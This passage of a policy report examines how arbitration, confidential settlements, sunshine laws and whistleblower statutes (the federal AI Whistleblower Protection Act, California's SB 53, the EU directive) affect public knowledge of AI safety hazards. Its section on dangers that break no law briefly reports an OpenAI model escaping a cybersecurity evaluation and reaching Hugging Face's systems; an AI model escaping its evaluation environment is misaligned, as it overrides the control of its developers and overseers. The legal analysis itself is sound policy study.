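Arbitration cannot explain the delay before September 2013, but it may have contributed to the delay over the next 20 months. If the judge had kept Douglas's case in court, his lawyer could have asked for the bank's records of dismissals, and a figure above 1,000 a year would have been hard for the OCC to ignore. But Douglas was one customer seeking at least $25,000, and the bank could have settled with him. By the time Chhabria ruled in the class action, the city and the OCC were both investigating, so his order probably delayed the customers' compensation more than it delayed the discovery of the fraud.

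Arbitration may have done more harm by discouraging customers from suing at all. Only 215 Wells Fargo customers had pursued arbitration since 2009, according to a report quoted by Public Citizen. Arbitrators heard 48 of those cases to the end, and seven customers received money. But most losses were tiny. The bank found fees on about 190,000 of the suspect accounts and refunded $6.1 million, or about $32 per account. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $32, in court or in arbitration. A class action was the only realistic private route, and it worked once the scandal had made the arbitration clause embarrassing. *Jabbari* ended in a $142 million class settlement in 2017.

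Employees talking to reporters did more than any lawsuit to expose the fraud. For its December 2013 story, the Los Angeles Times (2013) interviewed 28 former and seven current employees in nine states and obtained internal sales reports. Many asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation or trouble finding other work. The reporters also used court files, including Douglas's complaint and overtime suits by branch managers. Mike Feuer, the Los Angeles city attorney, said the story was the "catalyst" for his investigation, and his lawsuit prompted the OCC's bank-wide review. The OCC had read the story too, but its officials told the inspector general that they seldom change course because of press allegations.

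### What the CFPB counted

The CFPB was already studying arbitration before the scandal. Congress had ordered the research in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. The resulting *Arbitration Study* (2015) covered six markets, including credit cards, payday loans and mobile phone contracts. CFPB staff read 850 contracts and reviewed about 1,800 arbitration disputes over three years and 3,400 federal lawsuits, according to FinTech Futures' *CFPB Releases Arbitration Study; Considers Next Steps for Regulation* (2015).

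There were about 600 arbitrations a year, although arbitration agreements covered 80 million people in the credit card market alone. By comparison, about 32 million consumers a year were eligible for relief from class settlements, and cash payments averaged $220 million a year, according to Arnold & Porter's *CFPB Releases Much Anticipated Arbitration Clause Study* (2015). The CFPB study also found no sign that arbitration clauses lowered prices.

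Scheuneman and Pierce (2015), in *CFPB's Report to Congress*, criticize the CFPB for comparing the number of people who filed individual claims with the number eligible for class relief. The comparison is lopsided because filing a claim takes effort, while a person can be eligible for a class payment without knowing it, and $220 million spread over 32 million people is less than $7 each. The number eligible therefore overstates how much class actions compensate people.

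It is more useful as a measure of what becomes public. A class action puts one company's treatment of millions of people on the public record, even if each of them gets $7. The 600 arbitrations could not do that. In the CFPB's survey, more than three-quarters of respondents did not know whether their contract had an arbitration clause, and fewer than 7 percent of those covered by one realized that it limited their right to sue.

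### The 2017 rule and its repeal

In July 2017 the CFPB issued a rule based on the study. It barred financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. Companies could still arbitrate individual disputes, but had to send the agency the main papers from each case, including the claim, the company's answer and any award. The CFPB planned to start publishing these papers in 2019, with personal details removed.

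The record-keeping half of the rule would have revealed four of the five kinds of safety information, all except the company's internal documents. Even without the right to a public trial, a customer like Douglas could have left a public account of the forged signatures.

Congress repealed the rule before companies had to comply. The Senate voted 51 to 50 in October 2017, with Vice President Mike Pence breaking the tie, and President Trump signed the repeal on November 1. Opponents mainly objected that class actions enrich lawyers and raise costs for everyone else. That objection doesn't apply to publishing arbitration records, but Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which only lets it reject a rule as a whole. The act also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it.

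### What arbitration providers must publish in California

California has required private arbitration providers to disclose some data on their consumer cases since 2003. Section 1281.96 of its Code of Civil Procedure, which also covers employment cases, makes them post the data publicly and update it every quarter. The provider must name the business but not the consumer. It must also give the general type of dispute, how the case ended, the amounts claimed and awarded, the arbitrator's name and fee, and whether the consumer had a lawyer.

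This has made large studies possible. In *Arbitration Nation* (2019), Chandrasekher and Horton analyzed 40,775 consumer, employment and medical malpractice cases filed between 2010 and 2016. The cases came from the American Arbitration Association, JAMS, ADR Services and the arbitration office of the health company Kaiser (Preti Flaherty, *Lessons From "Arbitration Nation"*, 2019). According to UC Davis School of Law's *Reuters, Daily Journal highlight article by Professors Chandrasekher, Horton*, arbitration was "surprisingly affordable" for claimants, who did better with a lawyer than without one.

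Because the law requires providers to name the business, researchers can also check whether companies that arbitrate often do better than others. *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2015), an earlier study of the American Arbitration Association's consumer cases, found that the companies that arbitrated most often did especially well. Critics suspect that arbitrators favor companies that can hire them again. These companies may also have more experienced lawyers or settle their weak cases early, and it is hard to separate these explanations using the published data.

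The data are much less useful for finding a hazard. Suppose the user in the fasting example goes to arbitration and settles. The provider's spreadsheet might show the chatbot company's name, the words "personal injury", the filing and closing dates, and that the case settled. It would not include the fasting, the safeguard, the version of the chatbot or the heart damage. If all ten users filed claims, the spreadsheet would have ten similar rows, and a regulator could not tell whether they came from one design fault or ten unrelated ones.

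Awards can contain more detail, but arbitrators write them only for cases that reach a decision, and often give no reasons, according to Horton's abstract, quoted in Public Citizen's *Horton study finds lawless arbitrators*. The American Arbitration Association publishes awards without names, so even when an award explains what happened, it doesn't identify the company. The spreadsheet names companies but doesn't describe what happened.

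Section 1281.96 also doesn't make the terms of companies' contracts public, so Horton (2025) had to collect 582 arbitration clauses from America's 500 largest corporations by hand. Resnik, Garlock and Wang (2020), in *Collective Preclusion and Inaccessible Arbitration*, argue that companies that impose arbitration do not want customers and workers to share information about it. A statute requiring a few more fields in the published data, such as the product and the kind of injury, would be an easy improvement.

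### General Motors' ignition switches

In the General Motors (GM) case, families sued in open court rather than going through arbitration, and the company used confidential settlements. GM had fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A jolt or a heavy key ring could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut engine power and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

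GM had settled cases over these cars as early as 2005 and had demanded that the settlements be secret, according to MPR News' *GM recall* (2014). A family in such a case might have known that the airbags had failed but not that the switch was the reason, so the driver could easily have been blamed for the crash.

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in 2010 when the switch in her Cobalt slipped and the car skidded into another vehicle. Her parents sued, and their expert compared switches from different years and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. The lawsuit also revealed that GM engineers had known about the problem, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *General Motors Settles Initial Recall Lawsuit* (2015).

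GM then settled with the Meltons in September 2013. This was one of five confidential settlements GM made to avoid publicity about the switches, according to a New York Times report described in Gardner Business Media's *GM Internal Probe Focusing on Legal Department*. But evidence from the case had already prompted GM to revive an internal review. Five months after the settlement, GM told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, about the defect. It later recalled 2.6 million cars with the faulty switch.

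The law required GM to tell NHTSA about the defect much earlier than it did, because carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of learning of it. Settling with families did not remove that duty. The Justice Department charged GM with concealing the defect from the spring of 2012 until February 2014, and GM agreed to pay $900 million to resolve the criminal case. NHTSA also missed signs of the defect, deciding against investigating airbag failures in these cars in 2007 and again in 2010. Michigan Public (2015) notes that the agency faced criticism for not catching the defect.

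GM's failure to report the switch defect was therefore the main reason it was discovered late, and the regulator's own decisions were another. The confidential settlements removed another way it could have been discovered. If the Melton settlement had been public, NHTSA might have learned of the defect five months sooner. Openness in the earlier cases could have revealed it years sooner, but only if somebody had connected the cases, and it is unclear how much those families' lawyers had found out.

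The case also shows how much a determined plaintiff can contribute. The Meltons' expert found a change in a car part that a federal agency had missed despite two chances to investigate. The family later filed a second suit against GM and settled that confidentially too, in March 2015. Their lawyer said in a statement reported by Claims Journal (2015) that by then they had achieved their goal of exposing the defect and the cover-up.

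### Sunshine laws

Florida, Texas and Washington had already tried to stop settlements like GM's by adopting sunshine laws in the early 1990s. The federal court in South Carolina adopted a narrower rule in 2002.

| Rule | What it restricts | Does it reach settlements that nobody files in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act | Court orders and contracts that conceal a "public hazard" | Yes |
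| Texas Rule 76a | Sealing of court records, which include some unfiled papers about public health or safety | Yes, except for the amount paid |
| Washington's product and hazardous substance law | Confidentiality terms that a court has not found to be in the public interest | Yes |
| South Carolina federal Rule 5.03 | Sealing of settlement agreements | No |

Florida law defines a public hazard as something, such as a device, product, procedure or person, that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. A contract term that conceals such a hazard is void, and anyone substantially affected by the secrecy, including a news organization, may challenge the term in court. If the Meltons had sued in Florida, a term that stopped them from describing the switch would probably have been unenforceable.

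In Texas, a party that wants to seal a court record must give public notice and show at a hearing that a serious interest clearly outweighs both the presumption of openness and any harm to public health or safety. Washington's law covers only claims about products and hazardous substances, and a court may enforce secrecy in those cases only after finding, based on evidence, that secrecy serves the public interest. All three states give trade secrets some protection.

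The South Carolina rule is much simpler. It forbids judges to seal any settlement agreement filed with the court. The judges adopted it without exceptions, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judges adopt rule banning secret settlements* (2002), but another of the court's rules lets a judge suspend it for good cause. An early report by the Federal Judicial Center found no other federal district with such a ban.

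### What the sunshine laws changed

Lawyers for businesses and insurers predicted that the South Carolina rule would lead to more lawsuits and create "price floors", as each published payment became the minimum for the next claimant, according to Business Insurance's *Court seeks to ban sealed settlements* (2002). Joseph Anderson, the district's chief judge when it adopted the rule, told a Senate subcommittee five years later that cases had kept settling. He was in a good position to know, but he had championed the rule. The parties could also avoid it by not filing their agreements, so his account is weak evidence of what would happen under a ban that was harder to avoid.

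No controlled study seems to have measured how any of the four rules affected settlement rates, trials or the number of hazards disclosed. About two decades after Florida passed its act, a Florida Senate report still described disagreement over whether settlements depend on confidentiality. The nearest measurement comes from California, where Engstrom et al. found that harassment and discrimination cases kept settling after the state limited secrecy in those settlements. That makes a collapse in settlements unlikely under a product-safety law too, but a carmaker facing thousands of similar claims has more to lose from publicity than most employers.

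The ban on sealed settlements in the US District Court for the District of South Carolina misses most settlements because the parties never file them. It does work when a settlement comes before a judge. In *Martin v. American Honda Motor Company Inc*, Honda asked the court to remove the settlement amount from a transcript, and the judge refused, partly because of the ban.

But other drivers learn very little about a car from the settlement amount. *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements* discusses a woman's settlement with the pharmacy chain CVS in which both the amount CVS paid and what she and her lawyer learned in discovery remained unknown. An unsealed agreement would normally reveal only the amount.

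The Florida, Texas and Washington laws cover private contracts, but none of those states has an official who looks for illegal secrecy terms. Someone has to object to the terms, but the people who know about the agreement have been paid to keep quiet. *Tangled Incentives* (Benham, 2018) quotes a description of the usual bargain, in which the company makes a generous offer on condition that the plaintiff returns all the discovery material. In Florida, a reporter or a later victim may have the right to challenge such a deal but no way of learning that it exists.

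Texas judges have made the rule easier to avoid. In a 1998 tire case, *General Tire v. Kepple*, the state's supreme court held that a judge need not consider whether unfiled discovery documents are court records unless a party or an outsider who has joined the case raises the point. If both sides want secrecy, the rule may never come up. A company can also try to move a case to federal court, where Texas's procedural rules generally don't apply. Federal judges rarely refuse secrecy that both sides want. They approved 95 to 97 percent of jointly proposed protective orders, often without comment, according to Stanford Law School's *Transparency in Litigation*.

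Zitrin, in *The Laudable South Carolina Court Rules Must Be Broadened*, praises the South Carolina judges for taking a first step but also wants limits on secrecy in unfiled discovery and stronger ethics rules for lawyers. An ethics rule could forbid lawyers from offering or accepting a settlement that hides a danger to the public. It would apply even if the company settled before anyone sued, as long as a lawyer took part. Lawyers on both sides would risk their licenses by agreeing to the secrecy, although a state bar would still have to find out about it.

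## Laws that let AI insiders speak despite their contracts

Sunshine laws often fail because the people who know about a hidden danger have promised not to talk about it. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing to certain recipients, and many also override contracts that would prevent such reports.

No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railroads and food processing, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. Congress has not yet passed one for AI.

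### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not just AI developers. A hospital engineer who reported a dangerous diagnostic system could also use it.

A protected report can concern a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, or any violation of federal law connected with AI. It can also concern a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The person reporting must reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these descriptions, but doesn't have to be right.

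The bill protects people who report a problem to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. They can also report it to a supervisor, or to a colleague with the authority to deal with it. People who testify or help in an official investigation are protected too.

As under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. Someone who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), points out that the employee would only have to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's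 decision.

Employees could miss the bill's first deadline. They would have years to file the lawsuit, but they would have to complain to the department first. That complaint follows the procedure in an aviation safety law, which gives employees only 90 days. A researcher who spent six months looking for another job before complaining might be too late.

Under the anti-waiver provision, these rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract". An NDA therefore could not take away the right to make a protected report, and an arbitration agreement could not keep the retaliation claim out of court. Congress, unlike a state, can make exceptions to the Federal Arbitration Act, and OpenAI's arbitration agreement already allows for such exceptions.

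Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version, H.R. 3460, also has sponsors from both parties. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But in July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill as being in that committee.

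In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The protections were still not law in early December. If Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

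A different bill could help people who work on consumer chatbots. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes an October proposal to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) jurisdiction. The FTC polices deceptive claims to consumers, so if the bill passed, an employee might use it to report that a chatbot company had lied about a safeguard.

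### What would change for the dismissed researcher

Under the bill, the researcher's email objecting to the skipped hacking test could be a protected report, even if the researcher never contacted the government.

It is harder to say whether the email described a danger the bill covers. No federal law requires the test, so the researcher would have to rely on the "substantial and specific danger" provision. If the researcher wrote only "we skipped a required test", the email might not be specific enough. The email would be much stronger if the researcher wrote that the previous model could already break into poorly protected hospital networks and that nobody had checked whether the new one was more dangerous.

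The engineer in the fasting example would have an easier case, because their memo identified one safeguard, the users it protected, and a fourfold increase in the dangerous conversations it let through.

The researcher would also have to link the dismissal to the email. The three-week gap would help, but the company could give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a real dispute like this at OpenAI, which fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch she thought risky. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

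If the department took longer than 180 days, the researcher could sue in open court instead of going to private arbitration. Unlike under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, this right would not depend on what the company had told its investors.

The two sides could still settle confidentially. Under the aviation procedure, the Department of Labor would be a party to any settlement made while the complaint was before it, so an official would see the terms. No official would have to see the terms if the two sides settled after the researcher sued.

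The bill would protect reports to the government but not disclosures to the public. If the researcher gave the same email to a newspaper, the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it or enforcing an NDA. The agency might also keep the report confidential, so the public might never learn about the skipped test unless the agency acted or the researcher sued.

### California's SB 53

California already has a narrower law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. The number has probably grown since.

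Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of SB 53 to the government, because California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, covers violations of any law. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company promised the hacking test in its framework, skipping the test would be a violation, and the researcher could report it without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

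Reports about a danger that breaks no law get much less protection. According to the text on FindLaw, the statute protects these reports only if they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A narrow reading of that definition would include only part of a company's safety team, while a broad one might include anyone who works on information security. Contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, have no protection under either reading.

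The danger also has to amount to a "catastrophic risk". A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
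- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and neither would a cyberattack that a human told the model to carry out. The fasting chatbot would not count however many users it hurt, because it fits none of the three descriptions. An employee with a serious concern may also be unable to estimate the number of deaths.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. It also bars the developer from entering into a contract that prevents reports under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code.

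An earlier draft of California's AI law banned restrictive policies but did not mention contracts, and the Institute for Law & AI warned that it might not cover individual NDAs. The final version covers contracts but drops the draft's protection for contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection.

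SB 53's list of recipients does not include reporters or the public, so the law is narrower than some descriptions suggest. For example, two whistleblower lawyers wrote in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that it stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep employees from speaking publicly.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and every quarter the company must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. In the skipped-test example, the board could learn about the test even if the manager wanted to hide it. The company must also notify every covered employee of these rights, which could help because many AI insiders don't know their company's whistleblowing policy.

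SB 53 does not mention arbitration, so a researcher at OpenAI who sued under it for retaliation would probably end up before an arbitrator. But the law lets an employee ask a court for a temporary order, such as one that keeps them in their job, and the judge must consider how the retaliation might frighten colleagues. That request could create a public court record, though a company might argue that it belongs in arbitration too.

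The fines for retaliation are tiny for companies of this size. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* mentions penalties of up to $1 million, but LawAI says this limit applies to other violations of SB 53. The cost of losing a lawsuit to the employee probably deters companies more than the fine does.

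### Europe's rules

The European Union adopted a general Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and member countries have written it into national law. Since August 2, 2026, it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants. It also protects relatives and colleagues whom a company might punish for the report. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not cover family members, although spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

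The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the law, so a danger alone is generally not enough to qualify for protection. But the AI Act makes some dangers easier to report, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. A researcher in Paris whose employer skipped a hacking test could probably report a breach without showing that the model would cause deaths.

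European whistleblowers can sometimes go public as well. The directive protects them if they first reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action within the deadline, normally three months. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that the authority is unlikely to act effectively.

| | Federal bill | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
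| Contractors | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Danger that breaks no law | Protected if substantial and specific | Protected only for safety staff, and only if catastrophic | Generally not protected |
| Telling the press | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in some circumstances |
| Contracts that forbid a protected report | Unenforceable | Illegal to make or enforce | Unenforceable |
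| Predispute arbitration agreements | Overridden | Not mentioned | Overridden |

The EU's AI Office also has a reporting channel, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the world's first specifically for AI. One of them, Karl Koch, advised on it. An employee in San Francisco could use the channel to report on a model sold in Europe, but would probably struggle to get a European court to stop an American employer from retaliating.

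### What the federal bill leaves out

Some of the most detailed criticism of the federal bill comes from people who want Congress to pass it. Gitau and colleagues propose a long list of amendments. Sayidali and colleagues make several of the same points, but all three of them also worked on the Gitau piece, so their agreement is not independent support.

Sayidali and colleagues' most important objection is that the bill helps people only after they have spoken. It would make an NDA unenforceable against a protected report, but a company could keep the NDA in its contracts, and an employee who did not know the law might stay silent. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that found even unenforceable NDAs have this effect.

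One proposal is for Congress to copy SEC Rule 21F-17, which lets the SEC punish a company for a contract that impedes people from reporting to the agency, even if the company never enforces it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Research on noncompetes also supports the proposal.

**Outside evaluators**

AI developers often let outside organizations test a model before its release, sometimes without paying them. The bill protects people only against a business that pays for their work. If an unpaid evaluator reported that a developer had published only the favorable results, the bill would not stop the developer from cutting off the evaluator's access to its models.

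Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The Institute for Law & AI also wants protection for outside testers. Sarbanes-Oxley had a similar gap. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law's protection to subsidiaries' employees in 2010, eight years after passing it.

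**Equity and visas**

The bill promises double back pay but does not say whether that includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Suppose the dismissed researcher earned that much, half of it in equity, and lost about $836,000 in pay over 18 months out of work. If the court counted only salary, the doubled award would be about $836,000, just enough to replace the lost pay. If it counted equity too, the award would be about $1.67 million.

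Employees on work visas who lose their job may also have to leave the country. Under the proposed amendment, an employee who could show that retaliation had put their visa at risk would get permission to stay and work for up to two years, and longer if the case was still pending.

**Penalties**

Under the current bill, a company that retaliated against an employee would have to compensate them but would not pay a fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $5 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. They also propose prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate. The maximum sentence would be one year, or five if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. Most AI safety reports would fall into that category, so the five-year maximum would usually apply. That seems excessive, and it might lose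 the bill support that it needs.

**Dangers that break no law**

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection under current law, because it is unclear whether the risk itself was illegal.

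The bill would help, but Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could point to any cosmetic measure as a response. They somewhat overstate the problem, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond. Still, no other federal whistleblower law uses the phrase, lawyers could spend years arguing about it, and deleting it would do little harm.

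Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Without that change, a researcher who told federal officials that a company had broken SB 53 would have to show that the violation also involved a substantial and specific danger to qualify for the federal bill's protection.

### Trade secrets, national security and vague warnings

A whistleblower law that protected every disclosure would let an employee give a model's weights to a competitor and claim to be reporting a safety problem. The federal bill largely avoids this because it protects only reports to government officials and to people inside the company.

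The bill may give trade secrets too much protection. It covers only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not extend to reports of dangers that break no law. If a company legally skipped a hacking test, it could argue that a researcher who gave the test plans to an agency had not acted lawfully. The researcher could probably still describe what had happened, but the agency would have less evidence. Congress could fix this by extending the trade secret immunity to reports of any danger the bill covers.

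The bill raises a similar concern about national security, because it would let an employee take any member of Congress test results that show how a model could help someone build a weapon. Those results would be dangerous if they reached someone who wanted to build one. The Institute for Law & AI suggests creating a formal channel at an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI, such as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Congress could make this the only protected channel for trade secrets.

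With a single channel, the researcher would also know where to report. But one office can ignore a warning, as the OCC did with 700 complaints about Wells Fargo. It would be safer to create the channel and keep Congress as an alternative.

Employers may also worry that someone who dislikes a product decision will call it a danger and become impossible to fire. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" offers some protection against this, because courts have interpreted it in federal employee cases for about three decades. Illinois already applies a similar standard to all employers in the state. Under the procedure the bill borrows, a company can also win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These limits seem better suited to AI than SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, because an employee can describe a specific danger without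 predicting how many people it will hurt.

### Whether whistleblower laws increase reporting

Whistleblowers rarely won under Sarbanes-Oxley in its first three years. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), a study by the law professor Richard Moberly, found that only 3.6 percent won at the first stage of the Labor Department's process and 6.5 percent won on appeal. Some of their claims were presumably weak, but the AI bill would send people to the same department, and employees who heard about those odds would have little reason to trust the law.

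Money seems to make more difference. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies get much of their money from the government, and a person who reveals fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

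Tips to the SEC, which runs an award program for whistleblowers, also rose, from about 3,000 in the 2012 fiscal year to about 25,000 in 2024. But more than half of the 2024 tips came from two people, so the total is a poor measure of how many employees came forward. News coverage of large awards and changes in the stock market could also have increased the number of tips.

Reducing what people lose by reporting may be a cheaper way to encourage reports. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), found that workers filed more safety complaints when unemployment benefits became more generous. AI researchers don't depend on unemployment benefits, but the same reasoning supports protecting their equity and visas.

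None of these studies measured the effect of an anti-waiver provision. The closest evidence is Sockin and colleagues' study of Glassdoor reviews, in which workers disclosed more after states limited NDAs. This suggests that overriding the contracts would increase reporting even without a reward.

The federal AI bill offers whistleblowers no rewards, and copying the SEC's program would be difficult. The SEC bases its awards on the penalties companies pay for breaking the law, so a warning about a legal but dangerous model would earn nothing. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers who win a retaliation case receive their unvested equity early. The employer would pay, so the reward would not depend on a fine, but only people who had already suffered retaliation would receive it.

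## Laws that make disputes and incidents visible to regulators and the public

Whistleblower laws expose safety information only if an employee takes the risk of speaking out. Other laws can expose it by moving disputes into open court, requiring companies to report claims and incidents, or giving government investigators the power to demand answers.

### Bills to end forced arbitration

Two bills in Congress would go well beyond the 2022 act on sexual harassment cases. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Justice for Workers Act* (2026) would stop predispute arbitration agreements from forcing work disputes out of court. It covers employees, contractors and job applicants. It would also override existing agreements for disputes that arise after it becomes law.

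A company and a worker could still agree to arbitration once they had a dispute. The company would first have to explain in plain language that the worker may refuse, and the worker could not sign until at least 45 days after that. The bill would also ban class waivers in employment, which would reverse the result of *Epic Systems*.

The researcher who lost a job over the skipped hacking test could then sue in open court without having to show that the company misled its investors. But the bill changes only where the researcher can bring the claim, so the researcher would still need another law, such as California's section 1102.5, that makes the dismissal illegal.

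The U.S. House of Representatives' *Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal Act of 2025* (2025), known as the FAIR Act, would help chatbot users as well as workers because it covers consumer disputes, including those over "services related to digital technology". A judge would decide whether the Act applies, even if the contract gives that question to an arbitrator. Character.AI relied on such a term against A.F., whose case was then on hold for about six months. The Act's definition of a consumer dispute also includes third parties involved in providing a service, so Google would have found it harder to invoke Character.AI's terms.

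If either bill passed, the public would see the allegations in more complaints, any pattern across them, and perhaps some internal documents and outcomes. A company could avoid this disclosure by settling before anyone sued, because neither bill restricts confidential settlements. The FAIR Act also sets no conditions on arbitration agreements signed after a dispute begins, so the company in the fasting example could offer the user $5,000 towards the hospital bill in return for a promise to arbitrate the rest.

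Neither bill is close to passing. The House passed earlier versions of the FAIR Act in 2019 and 2022, but the Senate never voted on them. The current version has a Senate companion, according to LegiPlex's *Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal Act* (2025). LegiScan's *Restoring Justice for Workers Act* (2026) shows that the workers' bill went to two House committees on July 30, 2026. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

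### Why states can't pass their own bans

California has tried to ban forced arbitration at work. After two failed attempts, its legislature passed Assembly Bill 51 in 2019, which made it a crime for employers to require workers or applicants to agree to arbitrate certain claims. As JD Supra explains, legislators tried to avoid a conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act by leaving the agreements themselves enforceable, so a court would have enforced an agreement even if the employer had committed a crime by requiring it.

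Even so, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by two votes to one in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023) that the federal Act overrides the law. Employers in California can generally make other contract terms a condition of a job, so the majority saw the threat of prosecution as a penalty aimed at arbitration. According to Justia's *Chamber of Commerce of the US, et al v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the Act blocks a state rule that discriminates against forming arbitration agreements, even if the agreements remain enforceable. The dissenting judge, Carlos Lucero, thought California was only making sure that workers really consented.

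The same three judges had upheld most of the law and then reconsidered. In Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Signals States Can't Skirt Federal Arbitration Law*, lawyers at Mayer Brown, a firm that defends companies, count six Supreme Court rulings since *Concepcion* that struck down state limits on arbitration. A state ban that covered only AI safety claims would probably fail too, because it would also single out arbitration.

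States have more freedom to require disclosure, as California does of arbitration providers. A state could reduce the legal risk further by requiring companies to disclose every safety claim, whether it went to court, to arbitration or straight to settlement, because that rule would not single out arbitration.

### Making companies disclose disputes

No legislature seems to have proposed a disclosure rule specifically for disputes about AI safety. The closest measure is S09791, a bill apparently from New York that would require certain arbitrators in employment and consumer cases to disclose information. LegiPlex lists it among bills related to the FAIR Act. The three ideas below adapt existing rules for other products.

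**A sunshine rule for AI hazards**

A legislature could copy Florida's law on public hazards and state that AI models and their safeguards count as products. A contract could then no longer keep the engineer's memo about fasting secret if the chatbot was likely to injure more people. The public could see allegations, internal documents and settlement terms.

But a company could avoid the rule the way companies avoid the existing laws, by paying the only people who know about the agreement to stay quiet. The rule would work better if both sides had to send the attorney general a copy of any such settlement. An official with the right to challenge the secrecy would then know about it.

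**A public register of arbitration claims**

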